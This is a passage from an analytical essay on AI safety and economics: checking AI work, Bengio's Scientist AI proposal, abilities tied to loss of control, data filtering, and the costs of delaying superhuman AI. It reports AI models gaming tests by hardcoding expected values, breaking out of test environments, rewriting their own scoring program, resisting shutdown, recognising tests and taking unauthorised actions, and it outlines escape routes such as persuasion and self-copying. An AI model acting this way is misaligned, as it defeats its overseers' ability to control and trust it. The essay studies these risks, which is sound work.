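Mistakes lower the speed-up. If checking an attempt takes a fraction c of the time needed to do the task by hand, and the AI succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts and retries after each rejection, the reviewer checks 1/p attempts per task on average, and the speed-up falls from 1/c to p/c. When c is 10% and p is 50%, the speed-up is fivefold. If the reviewer instead does the task by hand whenever the first attempt fails, the speed-up is only about 1.7-fold.

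The table below applies the same limit to the ten-task economy used earlier to estimate the value of partial automation. In this version, AI does half the tasks, people check all of its work, workers can move between tasks, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5.

| Checking time as a share of doing the work | Largest speed-up on a task | Output of the economy | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
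| 50% | 2 times | 1.4 times | 12% |
| 10% | 10 times | 2.3 times | 44% |
| 1% | 100 times | 3.3 times | 77% |
| None | Unlimited | 4 times | 100% |

Checking everything at c = 10% would lose more than half of the gain, but output would still more than double. In this simple model, at least, AI can have transformative value even if a person approves every piece of work, as long as checking takes little effort.

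Checking an AI's work takes people the least effort when the work is a formal proof. A person has to confirm that the statement in Lean means what it should, and the computer checks the rest. Understanding the result can take far longer, as with the Riemann proof.

Code with good tests also takes little effort to check, though the tests become less reliable once a model learns to pass them without solving the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Anthropic's report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, sometimes did this by returning the exact values the tests checked for. The reviewer then has to read the code as well, which raises c.

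In biology and medicine, checking an AI's output often means running an experiment. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes each test as slow, costly and only partly informative.

Strategy is probably the worst case. To judge whether a company should enter a new market, a reviewer needs most of the facts that went into the advice, so c may be close to 100%. Even the outcome may not show whether the advice was good, since good plans sometimes fail. Long projects are also hard to review, because a mistake in the first week can spoil everything built on it. Checking every day reduces the risk of having to discard months of work, but it takes much more time than checking only at the end.

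A second AI could lower c by doing part of the checking, but the reviewer would then have to trust it. Scientist AI is the best-funded attempt to build an AI that deserves this trust.

### How Scientist AI is supposed to work

Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build an AI that predicts and explains without preferring any outcome. He thinks companies train their models in a way that gives the models goals nobody chose. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (Bengio, 2026) describes two stages of this training. A model first learns to imitate text written by people pursuing their own goals. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, to train it to reason, use software tools and win human raters' approval. A system trained to reach goals may also come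 to seek continued operation and control, because both are useful for almost any goal.

The proposed alternative, which Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, has four parts.

1. Software labels the training data. It records direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements as facts, and almost everything else as something somebody said. A claim from the Flat Earth Society becomes "the society stated this in 2025", and whether the claim is true becomes a question for the system to answer.
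2. A predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true in a given context. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach by starting with an open mind and taking all the data into account.
3. An explainer suggests further statements that bear on the question, such as the steps of a possible proof. The predictor judges each of them, and people can inspect the chain.
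4. A guardrail asks the predictor how much giving an answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with withholding it. If the increase is too large, the system gives no answer.

The predictor learns from a fixed set of data. Its developers must never reward it, or choose one version over another, because of what its answers caused after release. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. This training gives the predictor no incentive to influence what happens next, though it can still forecast the effects of its own answers.

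### What LawZero has proved

The main theorem gives an upper bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose answers would raise the odds of the specified harm above a set limit despite the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into groups with similar overall error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The chance of producing a dangerous predictor is then at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

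The proof is short. Training ends in one of the groups, and the dangerous share of each group is at most C × R. This bound is therefore useful only if C and R are small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be computed in practice.

The argument for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. For example, to do severe harm to 100 users, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot might have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

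The weakest part of the case is the assumption that errors are independent, which the theorem doesn't require but the tiny estimate of R does. Neural networks tend to make the same mistake on similar inputs. If one predictor in 1,000 generally missed slow psychological harm, that single fault could produce all 10,000 errors, and R would be closer to one in 1,000.

The argument that C is small is stronger. Training never rewards a predictor for causing an outcome, so it does not directly favour dangerous predictors. It could still favour them by accident, if some feature that reduces error also makes a predictor dangerous.

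The case also assumes that nobody chose the data to steer the result, and that the data contain enough information to reveal the relevant hazards. The guardrail must also work over a whole series of answers, since many small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, could add up. The theorem doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes, agents built on top of the predictor, or interactions between several predictors. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but the theorem doesn't prove that the predictor would be as capable as its rivals.

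LawZero has not yet shown a working Scientist AI. The labelling step has requirements but no finished algorithm, and Bengio and colleagues leave tests of their assumptions to future work. The one experimental paper on LawZero's research page tests whether existing open models can detect interference with their internal calculations. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' models. It should have the resources to try, since BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that the two governments are providing C$300 million, partly for computing power.

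### Can a forecast be neutral if it changes the outcome?

Suppose a bank's depositors read an AI's forecasts about the bank. If the AI forecasts a 10% chance of a bank run, few of them worry and the actual chance is 10%. If it forecasts 90%, they panic and the actual chance is 90%. Both forecasts are accurate, so accuracy alone is no basis for choosing between them, and whoever or whatever makes the choice affects how likely a run is.

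Bengio and colleagues reply that ordinary software outside the predictor should make this choice by explicit rules that people can audit. They illustrate how their training rule limits hidden steering. In their example, a number moves one step left or right at random, and a forecast of "right" makes a step right more likely. A predictor with a secret goal could bring the number to 5 by forecasting "right" whenever it was below 5 and "left" whenever it was above. A predictor that fully satisfied the rule would have to treat left and right as mirror images. Any pull towards 5 would come with an equal pull towards −5, so it couldn't hold the number at 5. It could still steer towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

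This is a good answer to the worry about secret goals, but somebody still has to write the rules for choosing between forecasts, and those rules will favour some outcomes over others. A company that followed the training rule also could not choose the next version of its predictor by how well earlier versions had worked for customers, which is how companies usually improve a product.

### From a plan to an action

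A written plan can do as much damage as an agent if people carry it out without understanding it. Someone might ask how to cure a disease and receive a sound plan whose tenth step is to build a powerful agent. Branwen warns that a summary may leave out a serious drawback, and that people check less as they come to trust a system. In Scientist AI, an honest predictor can estimate the harm a plan would cause, and a guardrail can withhold the plan. This partial remedy protects people who want to avoid harm, but someone who wants to cause harm would look for a version without the guardrail.

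A scaffold can turn a predictor into an agent, just as it can a chatbot. It queries the predictor for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carries out that action, feeds back the result and repeats. A commenter on *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, the 2025 paper in which Bengio's team proposed Scientist AI, gives the example of a system that rates chess moves. The system is a classifier, but it becomes a player once somebody uses its highest-rated answer as a move. Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantees don't prevent this, and LawZero is working on agents. They argue that the goals would then be in code that people can read. That is an advantage over goals hidden in a network, but how much it helps depends on who writes the code.

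### Does training for results produce drive?

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers can choose to make a highly capable system passive. Developers train a modern AI by rewarding success rather than designing its behaviour line by line, so the system learns whatever behaviour succeeds. Solving hard problems takes persistence and a readiness to work around obstacles, so the system tends to become more driven as it becomes more effective. One of their examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test.

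Bengio agrees with most of this as an account of current models, but disagrees about whether another kind of training would avoid it. AlphaFold shows that a network can become superhuman at one task by learning to predict, with no sign of pursuing goals. But hard questions in science or mathematics may require a system to search through possible explanations, and searching well looks a lot like pursuing a goal. Bengio and colleagues answer that a hidden goal would have to appear in the system's explanations or cause a coordinated pattern of errors, which training would penalise. They concede that a network might hold beliefs it can't express in words.

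Reinforcement learning has become a standard way to teach models to reason, which counts somewhat against Scientist AI. But the theorem rules out only rewards that would make a system prefer some future states of the world, and a reward for the right answer to a fixed mathematical problem may not do that. The most informative test would be whether a predictor trained under LawZero's rules can compete with the leading models on hard problems, and none has yet done so.

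### Which benefits survive without autonomy?

Autonomy adds the least value when the work takes much longer than a person needs to approve it. If a scientist spends an hour approving a month-long laboratory experiment, the approval adds less than 1% to the total time, but a minute spent approving a one-second software experiment makes it take 61 times as long. AI that needs human approval should therefore still provide much of the benefit in medicine, materials and biology, where trials and experiments take months or years.

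A passive system can also make slow experiments more productive by forecasting their results. *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks* describes how probabilistic predictions can guide the design of experiments without a reinforcement-learning agent. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI research, where forecasts can help researchers choose among more experiments than they can run, and *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) addresses the same problem. Suppose a laboratory has 100 candidates, 10 of which would work, and can test only 10. If it chose at random, it would find one on average. If forecasts raised the success rate among the chosen candidates to 40%, it would find four from the same number of tests.

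An AI can keep much of its speed if it acts only inside a closed computation. FunSearch ran about a million programs without anyone approving each one, and people needed to examine only the best results. This is safest when the search can only propose and score candidate solutions. Capable agents may get out of the closed computation. Bengio describes recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to avoid detection.

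An AI that doesn't act on its own saves only part of the labour that one acting alone could save. A translator who checks a machine's draft may get through several times as much text, but a company that wants to run a call centre at night with nobody on duty needs an AI that can act on its own. In the ten-task economy, if checking the work takes half as long as doing it, only 12% of the possible gain is achieved. Much of management and long-term planning may be this slow to check.

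An AI that drives a car can't wait for a person to approve each action, and neither can an AI in some kinds of competition. For example, a person defending a computer network might need ten minutes to approve each response to an attack. That is fast enough against human intruders who take days, but too slow against an automated attack that finishes in five minutes.

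## Which capability profiles limit the risk of losing control?

An AI that can respond to a cyberattack without waiting for approval is more useful, but its operators have less chance to stop it if it makes a mistake. Operators can reduce the danger by restricting what the AI may do. Developers can also build it without some of the abilities that would make it hard to stop, which gives some protection even if the restrictions fail.

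Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't correct or stop it. Misuse means that people deliberately cause harm with a system that works as they intend. The two risks depend on partly different abilities, so a system can be safe in one respect and dangerous in the other.

### Abilities that make an AI hard to control

Researchers who study loss of control worry about five abilities in particular.

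- Planning over long periods lets a system pursue something for days or weeks and recover from setbacks. An operator who reviews each action separately may see nothing wrong with any of them.
- Knowledge of its own situation includes knowing who oversees it and whether it is in a test. A system that recognises tests can behave well in them and differently afterwards.
- Cyber skill could let a system enter other computers, interfere with monitoring or copy itself to a place its operators can't reach.
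- Persuasion could get a person to grant access or ignore a warning. This route is open even to a system that can only hold conversations.
- AI research ability could let a system improve itself or influence how its developers train its successors.

A system also needs some tendency to use these abilities against its operators. Developers try to train that tendency away but can't yet verify that they have succeeded. If the system lacks these abilities, its tendencies matter much less.

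If an AI needed several abilities to escape human control, completely lacking any one of them would prevent it. If it had to get through four stages, each needing a different ability, and had a 50% chance at each, it would escape about 6% of the time. But one ability can often replace another. An AI that can't break into a computer may be able to talk somebody into giving it the password.

People can also lose control of an AI that doesn't resist. Removing its cyber skills would not stop an organisation from handing over decisions one by one until nobody understands them well enough to take them back, or stop somebody from deliberately releasing an agent with no one in charge.

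### What the experiments have found

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. For each study, three reviewers judged whether the experiment measured the right property, whether it covered all of that property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. Some studies examined several properties, so the counts below add up to more than 19.

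| Property | Meaning | Studies | Verdict on the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Makes and carries out plans by itself | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Copies itself and keeps the copies running | 2 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Learns a goal that fits its training but is not the intended one | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changes people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible |
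| Reward hacking | Exploits flaws in how its trainers score it | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resists being shut down | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knows and uses facts about itself and its circumstances | 6 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Creates false beliefs to get a result | 7 | Weakly plausible |

"Weakly plausible" describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the size of the risk. The reviewers mostly marked studies down for artificial conditions. In one experiment on self-preservation, 16 leading models faced an invented crisis in which they were about to be shut down, and models acted to protect themselves. But harmful action was the only way to keep pursuing the assigned goal, so the models may simply have been trying to complete their task.

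In an experiment on reward hacking, researchers trained models on a series of tasks that offered more and more opportunities to cheat. Some models then rewrote the program that scored them, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened less than 1% of the time, but further training didn't eliminate it.

Although the review appeared in October 2026, it covers only systems available up to mid-2025. Its verdict on situational awareness is the most outdated. In 2026 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that a Claude 4.6 model remarked on being tested so often that the results couldn't provide reliable evidence of how it would otherwise behave. The review's eight properties also don't include cyber skill or AI research ability.

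Better evidence may be impossible to get responsibly. For example, the most realistic test of whether a model can spread across the internet would be to let it try. Uuk and colleagues therefore warn against being reassured by weak evidence. The prevailing view among safety researchers in mid-2026 was that AI systems couldn't yet cause a full loss of control, though in some experiments they had used their existing abilities to avoid being replaced.

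### Five profiles compared

In the table below, (E) marks an entry that rests mainly on evidence and (J) one that rests mainly on judgement.

| Profile | Value it can reach | Loss-of-control risk | Misuse risk | Does it tend to turn into something stronger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow predictor, such as AlphaFold | Large within one field (E) | Very low (J) | Low in most fields, severe in a few (J) | Rarely (J) |
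| Narrow autonomous system, such as a driverless car | Large within one industry, if it can spread (J) | Low, though one fault can affect a whole fleet (E) | Depends on what it controls (J) | Rarely (J) |
| General adviser that takes no actions | Large where people can check its advice quickly (J) | Low to moderate (J) | High (J) | Yes, because a scaffold can make it an agent (E) |
| General agent limited to short tasks in one domain | Large in a domain such as software (J) | Moderate (J) | High in some domains, such as cybersecurity (J) | Yes, if somebody relaxes the limits (E) |
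| General agent that can do AI research | Highest (J) | Highest (J) | High (J) | Yes, because it can help build its successor (E) |

Most of the ratings in the loss-of-control column are based on judgement because nobody has observed a full loss of control. Driverless cars are the exception, since Waymo took its cars off every freeway within a day when their driving went wrong.

Narrow systems are also easier to test. Relins and Birks (2026) explain why in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, using the police as their main example. The developer of a face-matching system can run it on thousands of pairs of photographs with known answers, count the errors and check whether they are more common for one ethnic group. No comparable test exists for a general model that summarises intelligence about a suspect. The summary can mislead by leaving something out, even if every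 sentence in it is true.

Relins and Birks focus mainly on fairness and accountability, and they acknowledge that narrow systems have a poor record in criminal justice. But their argument also applies to loss of control. A tester can examine a face-matching system's whole job, but nobody has a complete list of what a general model can do, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed until someone finds the prompt that triggers it.

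With the general adviser, a person approves every action, which lowers the risk but loses part of the value an agent would provide. The risk stays low only while the system remains an adviser, and even the Scientist AI proposal acknowledges that other people could build an agent on top of it.

The risk of the short-task agent depends on where its limits come from. If a company ends every session after ten minutes and erases the agent's memory, the agent has little opportunity to carry out a long plan. But if it can save notes to a file and read them in the next session, it can continue where it stopped, and the ten-minute limit restricts it much less. Software that preserved GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, for example, raised its score on puzzle games by 37 points. Removing a limit in the surrounding software is also easier than adding an ability the model never learned.

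Keep The Future Human requires an estimate of the chance that an autonomous system will fail, and that chance would have to be very low. If an agent had a one-in-a-million chance of breaking its limits in each session and customers ran a million sessions a day, its developer should expect about one failure a day. Developers can't yet show that a general agent's chance of failure is as low as one in a million.

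### Can a narrow system cause a catastrophe?

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) says that general-purpose models carry risks "that narrow and task-specific systems do not carry". It lists help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the ability to attack computer systems, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown.

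They are probably right about resistance to shutdown. A protein predictor has no information about its operators and couldn't act on it if it did. Their claim is much weaker for biological weapons. Software that designs proteins to bind to a chosen target works the same way whether its user wants to cure a disease or cause one, and the better it works, the more it could help either user. Google DeepMind left viral proteins out of the AlphaFold database because of this concern, even though AlphaFold only predicts protein shapes.

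An attacker has to turn a design into something that works before it can hurt anybody, and this slows them down just as it slows down a drug company. Specialised tools also take expertise to use, but general models could reduce how much is needed. In OpenAI's protein experiments, a general model did much of the design work and specialised models completed it. The same combination could help someone without a biologist's training, so the most serious misuse may come from narrow and general models used together.

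The size of this risk remains a matter of judgement. Narrowness by itself protects against loss of control, but not against misuse. Keep The Future Human compares the two dangers to "a chainsaw, versus a pet tiger". A chainsaw won't turn on its owner, as a tiger might, but it can still do terrible damage in the wrong hands. Protection against misuse requires other measures, such as checks on who can use the most capable biological models and companies screening orders for synthetic DNA.

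### Is a model safe if it falls short of general competence?

Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute disclosed nineteen events, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems and people. A model can therefore be dangerous before it can do most of what a capable adult does.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It finds that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without the company's permission. Starting one is much easier than keeping it going once people notice, so the ability to start one is still far from a lasting loss of control.

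General competence is a poor measure of danger because it averages many abilities, most of which have little to do with escaping control. A model that can't arrange for a contractor to decorate a bathroom may still be excellent at finding flaws in software. The ten-ability score that put GPT-5 at 57% doesn't include cyber skill, persuasion or AI research. Two models could therefore fall under the same limit on total score and still pose very different risks.

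Weaknesses provide some protection against losing control. For example, a model that forgets everything between sessions will struggle to carry out a plan that takes months. But developers are working hard to remove this weakness because customers want agents that remember, and protection that depends on weaknesses that customers want fixed probably won't last.

### AI research can change the whole profile

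AI research is one skill in a capability profile, but it can change all the others. A model that is bad at long-term planning could help its developers train a successor that is good at it. That successor might exceed a capability limit that the first model stayed within.

METR has made the best outside estimate of how far this has gone. About two and a half full-time-equivalent staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results, which compare recent progress on well-defined tasks with progress between March 2024 and October 2025.

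| Method | Speed of progress compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's combined benchmark score | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR concludes that progress has roughly doubled but wouldn't be surprised by a factor closer to 1.3 or 3. The result is lower when other developers' models are included, and METR offers two possible reasons. The figures may understate how fast Anthropic progressed earlier, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

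METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, this means that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, and would have been about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training doesn't explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence that a shortage of computing power won't soon stop the process, though it comes from one company.

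Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

A small experiment supports the general direction. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned researchers either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot covered a single task with an easily measured result, the kind of work AI does best.

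AI can speed up researchers without replacing them. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, though it was a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers. People therefore still do work that AI research needs, and they can refuse to do it.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it if progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and wrote in a personal capacity.

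Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. For example, if one unit of progress takes 12 months and each later unit takes half as long as the one before, ten units would take just under 24 months. At a steady doubled speed of six months per unit, they would take five years. METR found a faster rate of progress, but it is too early to know whether that rate will keep rising.

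Removing AI research ability would also remove much of a general model's value, because AI research consists largely of programming, mathematics and designing experiments, which customers want for other purposes. A company could instead forbid its agents to work on AI, but the agents would keep the ability and the company would give up an advantage over its rivals.

Human approval is more practical just before a training run begins. Training a leading model takes weeks or months, so taking a day to decide whether to start would hardly slow it down. Checking whether the finished model is safe takes much longer, and AI companies increasingly use AI to help with that too. If the AI that checks a new model shares its faults, human approval may add little protection.

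### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

Developers can shape a model's capability profile before training by filtering the data to try to prevent the model from acquiring an unwanted ability. They can also use pruning and distillation to try to make a narrower model from one that already has the ability.

The best-known test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which concerned knowledge related to biological threats. The team used a list of terms to find suspicious documents, checked those with a small classifier, and removed the ones judged dangerous. They then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining text. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

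The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and did about as well as before on unrelated ones. The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, the equivalent of more than 2,000 full-length books. The filtered models resisted this retraining substantially, more than ten times as well as models protected by methods applied after training. This resistance matters most for models anyone can download, because their developers can't stop users from retraining them.

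But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in a prompt or the models found it with a search tool. Filtering is therefore a better safeguard for an adviser with no internet access than for an agent that can look things up.

In a later paper, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford removed individual words and passages from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their filtering reduced medical ability as much as removing documents did, with less damage to other abilities, and it became more effective as models grew. At the largest size they trained, a filtered model would have needed about 7,000 times as much computing power to match an unfiltered model's medical performance. These models were all small, so the result may not hold for the leading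 ones.

A filter also removes useful material. Suppose 1% of a million documents are dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of those but wrongly removes 2% of the rest. It removes 9,500 dangerous documents and 19,800 harmless ones. Many of the harmless ones will probably be about related subjects, such as vaccines or the spread of disease, so researchers who protect people from epidemics would lose the most. A more lenient classifier would keep more of this material but also let more dangerous documents through.

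Filtering training data works best on a body of knowledge that is small and easy to recognise. Planning and persuasion are much harder to remove, since a model can learn them from novels, histories, business advice and ordinary arguments. A developer could remove papers about AI, but a model that is good at programming and mathematics could probably learn much of the subject from papers in its prompt. Filtering is therefore more useful against some kinds of misuse than against loss of control.

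Developers could preserve more of a model's value to researchers by training two versions, one with sensitive biology data for approved laboratories and one without it for everyone else. Vaccine researchers would keep their tool, but developers would have to pay for more training and protect the unfiltered version from theft.

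## What might only superhuman general AI provide, and what does waiting for it cost?

Leaving out the abilities that make an AI hard to control also means giving up any benefits that depend on them. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that these benefits include protection from other people's dangerous AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei expects general AI to produce up to a century of medical progress in a decade.

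### Yudkowsky's argument about weak AI

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that no AI weak enough to be safe is strong enough to stop others from building a dangerous one.

1. Chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so more and more groups will be able to build an AI that could kill everyone. Yudkowsky expects five others to reach that point within two years of the first. If the leading companies all hold back, they only delay this.
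2. A weak, safe system doesn't stop those groups. A sponge is very safe too, but owning one won't prevent a careless rival from destroying the world six months later.
3. Somebody therefore has to use AI for a "pivotal act", a single large action that prevents anyone else from building dangerous AI. Yudkowsky's stand-in example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips most AI runs on. He doesn't recommend this, but thinks it only mildly overstates the power a real pivotal act would need.
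4. If people could do such a thing with their own abilities or a weak AI, they could do it now. They can't, so they need an AI that solves problems they can't solve, and an AI that capable is dangerous unless its builders have aligned it successfully. They couldn't train it by trial and error on the real task either, because nobody gets a thousand failed attempts at destroying the world's GPUs.

The last step rests largely on people having looked for a weak pivotal act and found none. That is fair evidence against a single easy solution, but weaker evidence against a combination of measures or against governments doing the job themselves.

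The most obvious alternative is a treaty, but Yudkowsky argues that it would only buy time unless it halted progress in both chips and algorithms everywhere. If a dangerous AI needs 100,000 chips today and better algorithms halve that number every year, about 100 chips would be enough after ten years, and inspectors would have far more trouble finding those than a giant data centre. Still, ten years would give safety researchers a long time to work, and Yudkowsky now favours this route himself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have since called for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms.

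Bostrom also lists ways a ban could backfire. Some countries might cheat, or the work might move into military programmes. Hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. A ban strict enough to prevent all this would need a powerful enforcement body, which could become oppressive.

Several modest measures together might also do much of what a pivotal act is supposed to do. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that somebody builds an uncontrollable AI, and five measures, such as chip controls and inspections, each remove 30% of the remaining risk. The yearly chance falls to 1.7%, and the ten-year chance from 65% to 16%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a very capable AI might get past several measures at once.

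AI could supply some of these measures. Keep The Future Human proposes a national programme that would use AI tools to rewrite existing software in a form that people can prove secure. This is fairly realistic, because general models are already good at writing formal proofs. But it would protect only against the attacks the proofs cover, and an AI could still persuade an employee to let it in. Aguirre also hopes AI can help with problems where everyone would gain from cooperating but whoever moves first would lose out, as is largely true of a race to build AI.

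Yudkowsky's argument concerns protection from dangerous AI, so even if he is right, weak AI could still cure diseases and double incomes. But people would enjoy those gains only until somebody built dangerous AI. The argument also isn't a reason to hurry, because Yudkowsky doesn't think anyone currently knows how to build strong AI safely.

### Which parts of Amodei's forecast need general AI?

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicts that powerful AI could deliver the next 50–100 years of progress in biology within 5–10 years. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. It would run as millions of copies, each working at 10–100 times human speed.

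Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or change living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the progress in biology. He thinks a lack of ingenuity limits them more than experiments do. The same few researchers often make several of them, and many could have come much earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei argues that with far more talent, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often.

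The work between an idea and a healthier patient has very different requirements at each stage.

| Step | What it mainly needs |
|---|---|
| Predicting protein structures and designing molecules | Narrow tools |
| Seeing a new use for a known fact, as with CRISPR | Broad knowledge, though a passive adviser might be enough |
| Planning and supervising thousands of projects at once | General agents, or many more scientists |
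| Growing cells, testing animals and building instruments | Time, laboratories and money |
| Testing treatments in people | Patients, time and regulators' approval |
| Making and delivering treatments | Factories, clinics and money |

Generality and autonomy matter most for planning and supervision. Amodei insists on this point, describing a "virtual biologist" that does the whole job instead of a tool that analyses data. But he doubts that even powerful AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, because experiments take time and some have to follow others. Much of the speed would have to come from running projects in parallel. Ten times as many projects could need roughly ten times as many laboratories, unless better ideas reduced the number of experiments per project.

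Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks a treatment with a large effect could go from start to finish in a year. This is plausible for infections, since people catch them or don't within months, but much less plausible for ageing, which takes decades. His forecast includes a doubling of the human lifespan to 150, which nobody could confirm directly within ten years. He acknowledges that researchers would need to measure a reliable early sign of ageing instead.

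By definition, the forecast covers progress that human biologists would have made anyway by about the end of the century, so powerful AI only makes that progress happen sooner.

### Aguirre's case for waiting

Aguirre accepts that people would have to wait longer for cures without AGI, and calls this "a real cost". But he argues that the world already has millions of talented people, and that tools can make them much more productive. If some enormous benefit turns out to need superhuman AI, people can wait until somebody can build it safely and "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards", whereas a rushed mistake might be impossible to undo.

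The claim is weakest where it says "almost everyone", because about 60 million people die each year. A benefit that arrived 20 years later would come too late for roughly 1.2 billion people. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how many of them superhuman AI would have saved and how much safer waiting would make it to build.

### What a year's delay costs

For illustration, suppose superhuman AI would prevent half of the 60 million deaths each year. A year's delay would then result in 30 million deaths, or about 0.4% of people now alive, while extinction would kill everyone. Counting only these deaths, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

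Suppose the risk starts at 10% and each year of safety research removes a tenth of what remains. The first year lowers the risk by 1 percentage point, which easily justifies the delay. The ninth year's reduction of 0.43 points still justifies it, but the tenth year's 0.39 does not, so the best wait is nine years, by which time the risk is 3.9%. If the research doesn't reduce the risk, waiting only leads to more deaths.

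Good narrow tools reduce the number of deaths caused by waiting because they save some of the people superhuman AI would save. If tools could prevent half of the deaths that superhuman AI would prevent, a year's delay would lead to 15 million deaths, and the break-even point would fall to about 0.2 percentage points. The best wait in the example would lengthen to 16 years, and the risk would fall to 1.9%. But the tools have to reach patients first, and AI has yet to produce an approved drug.

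The same method can compare Amodei's route with Aguirre's. Suppose superhuman AI would deliver 50 years of medical progress in 5 years, while tools would take 25. Suppose also that both would eventually prevent 30 million deaths a year, with the benefits growing steadily until then. About 300 million more people would then die if we relied on tools, a number equal to about 4% of people now alive. Relying on tools would still be the better choice if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 4 percentage points.

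These examples count every death equally, although most people who die in a given year are old and extinction would also kill the young. If AI only gave people back an ordinary lifespan, counting years of life instead of deaths would strengthen the case for waiting. This choice would matter much less if AI could make old people young again.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) calculates the largest one-off extinction risk worth accepting for an AI that raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. That risk depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which economists represent with the parameter γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same well-being, but when γ is 2 or 3, each doubling adds less than the one before and well-being approaches a ceiling.

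| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
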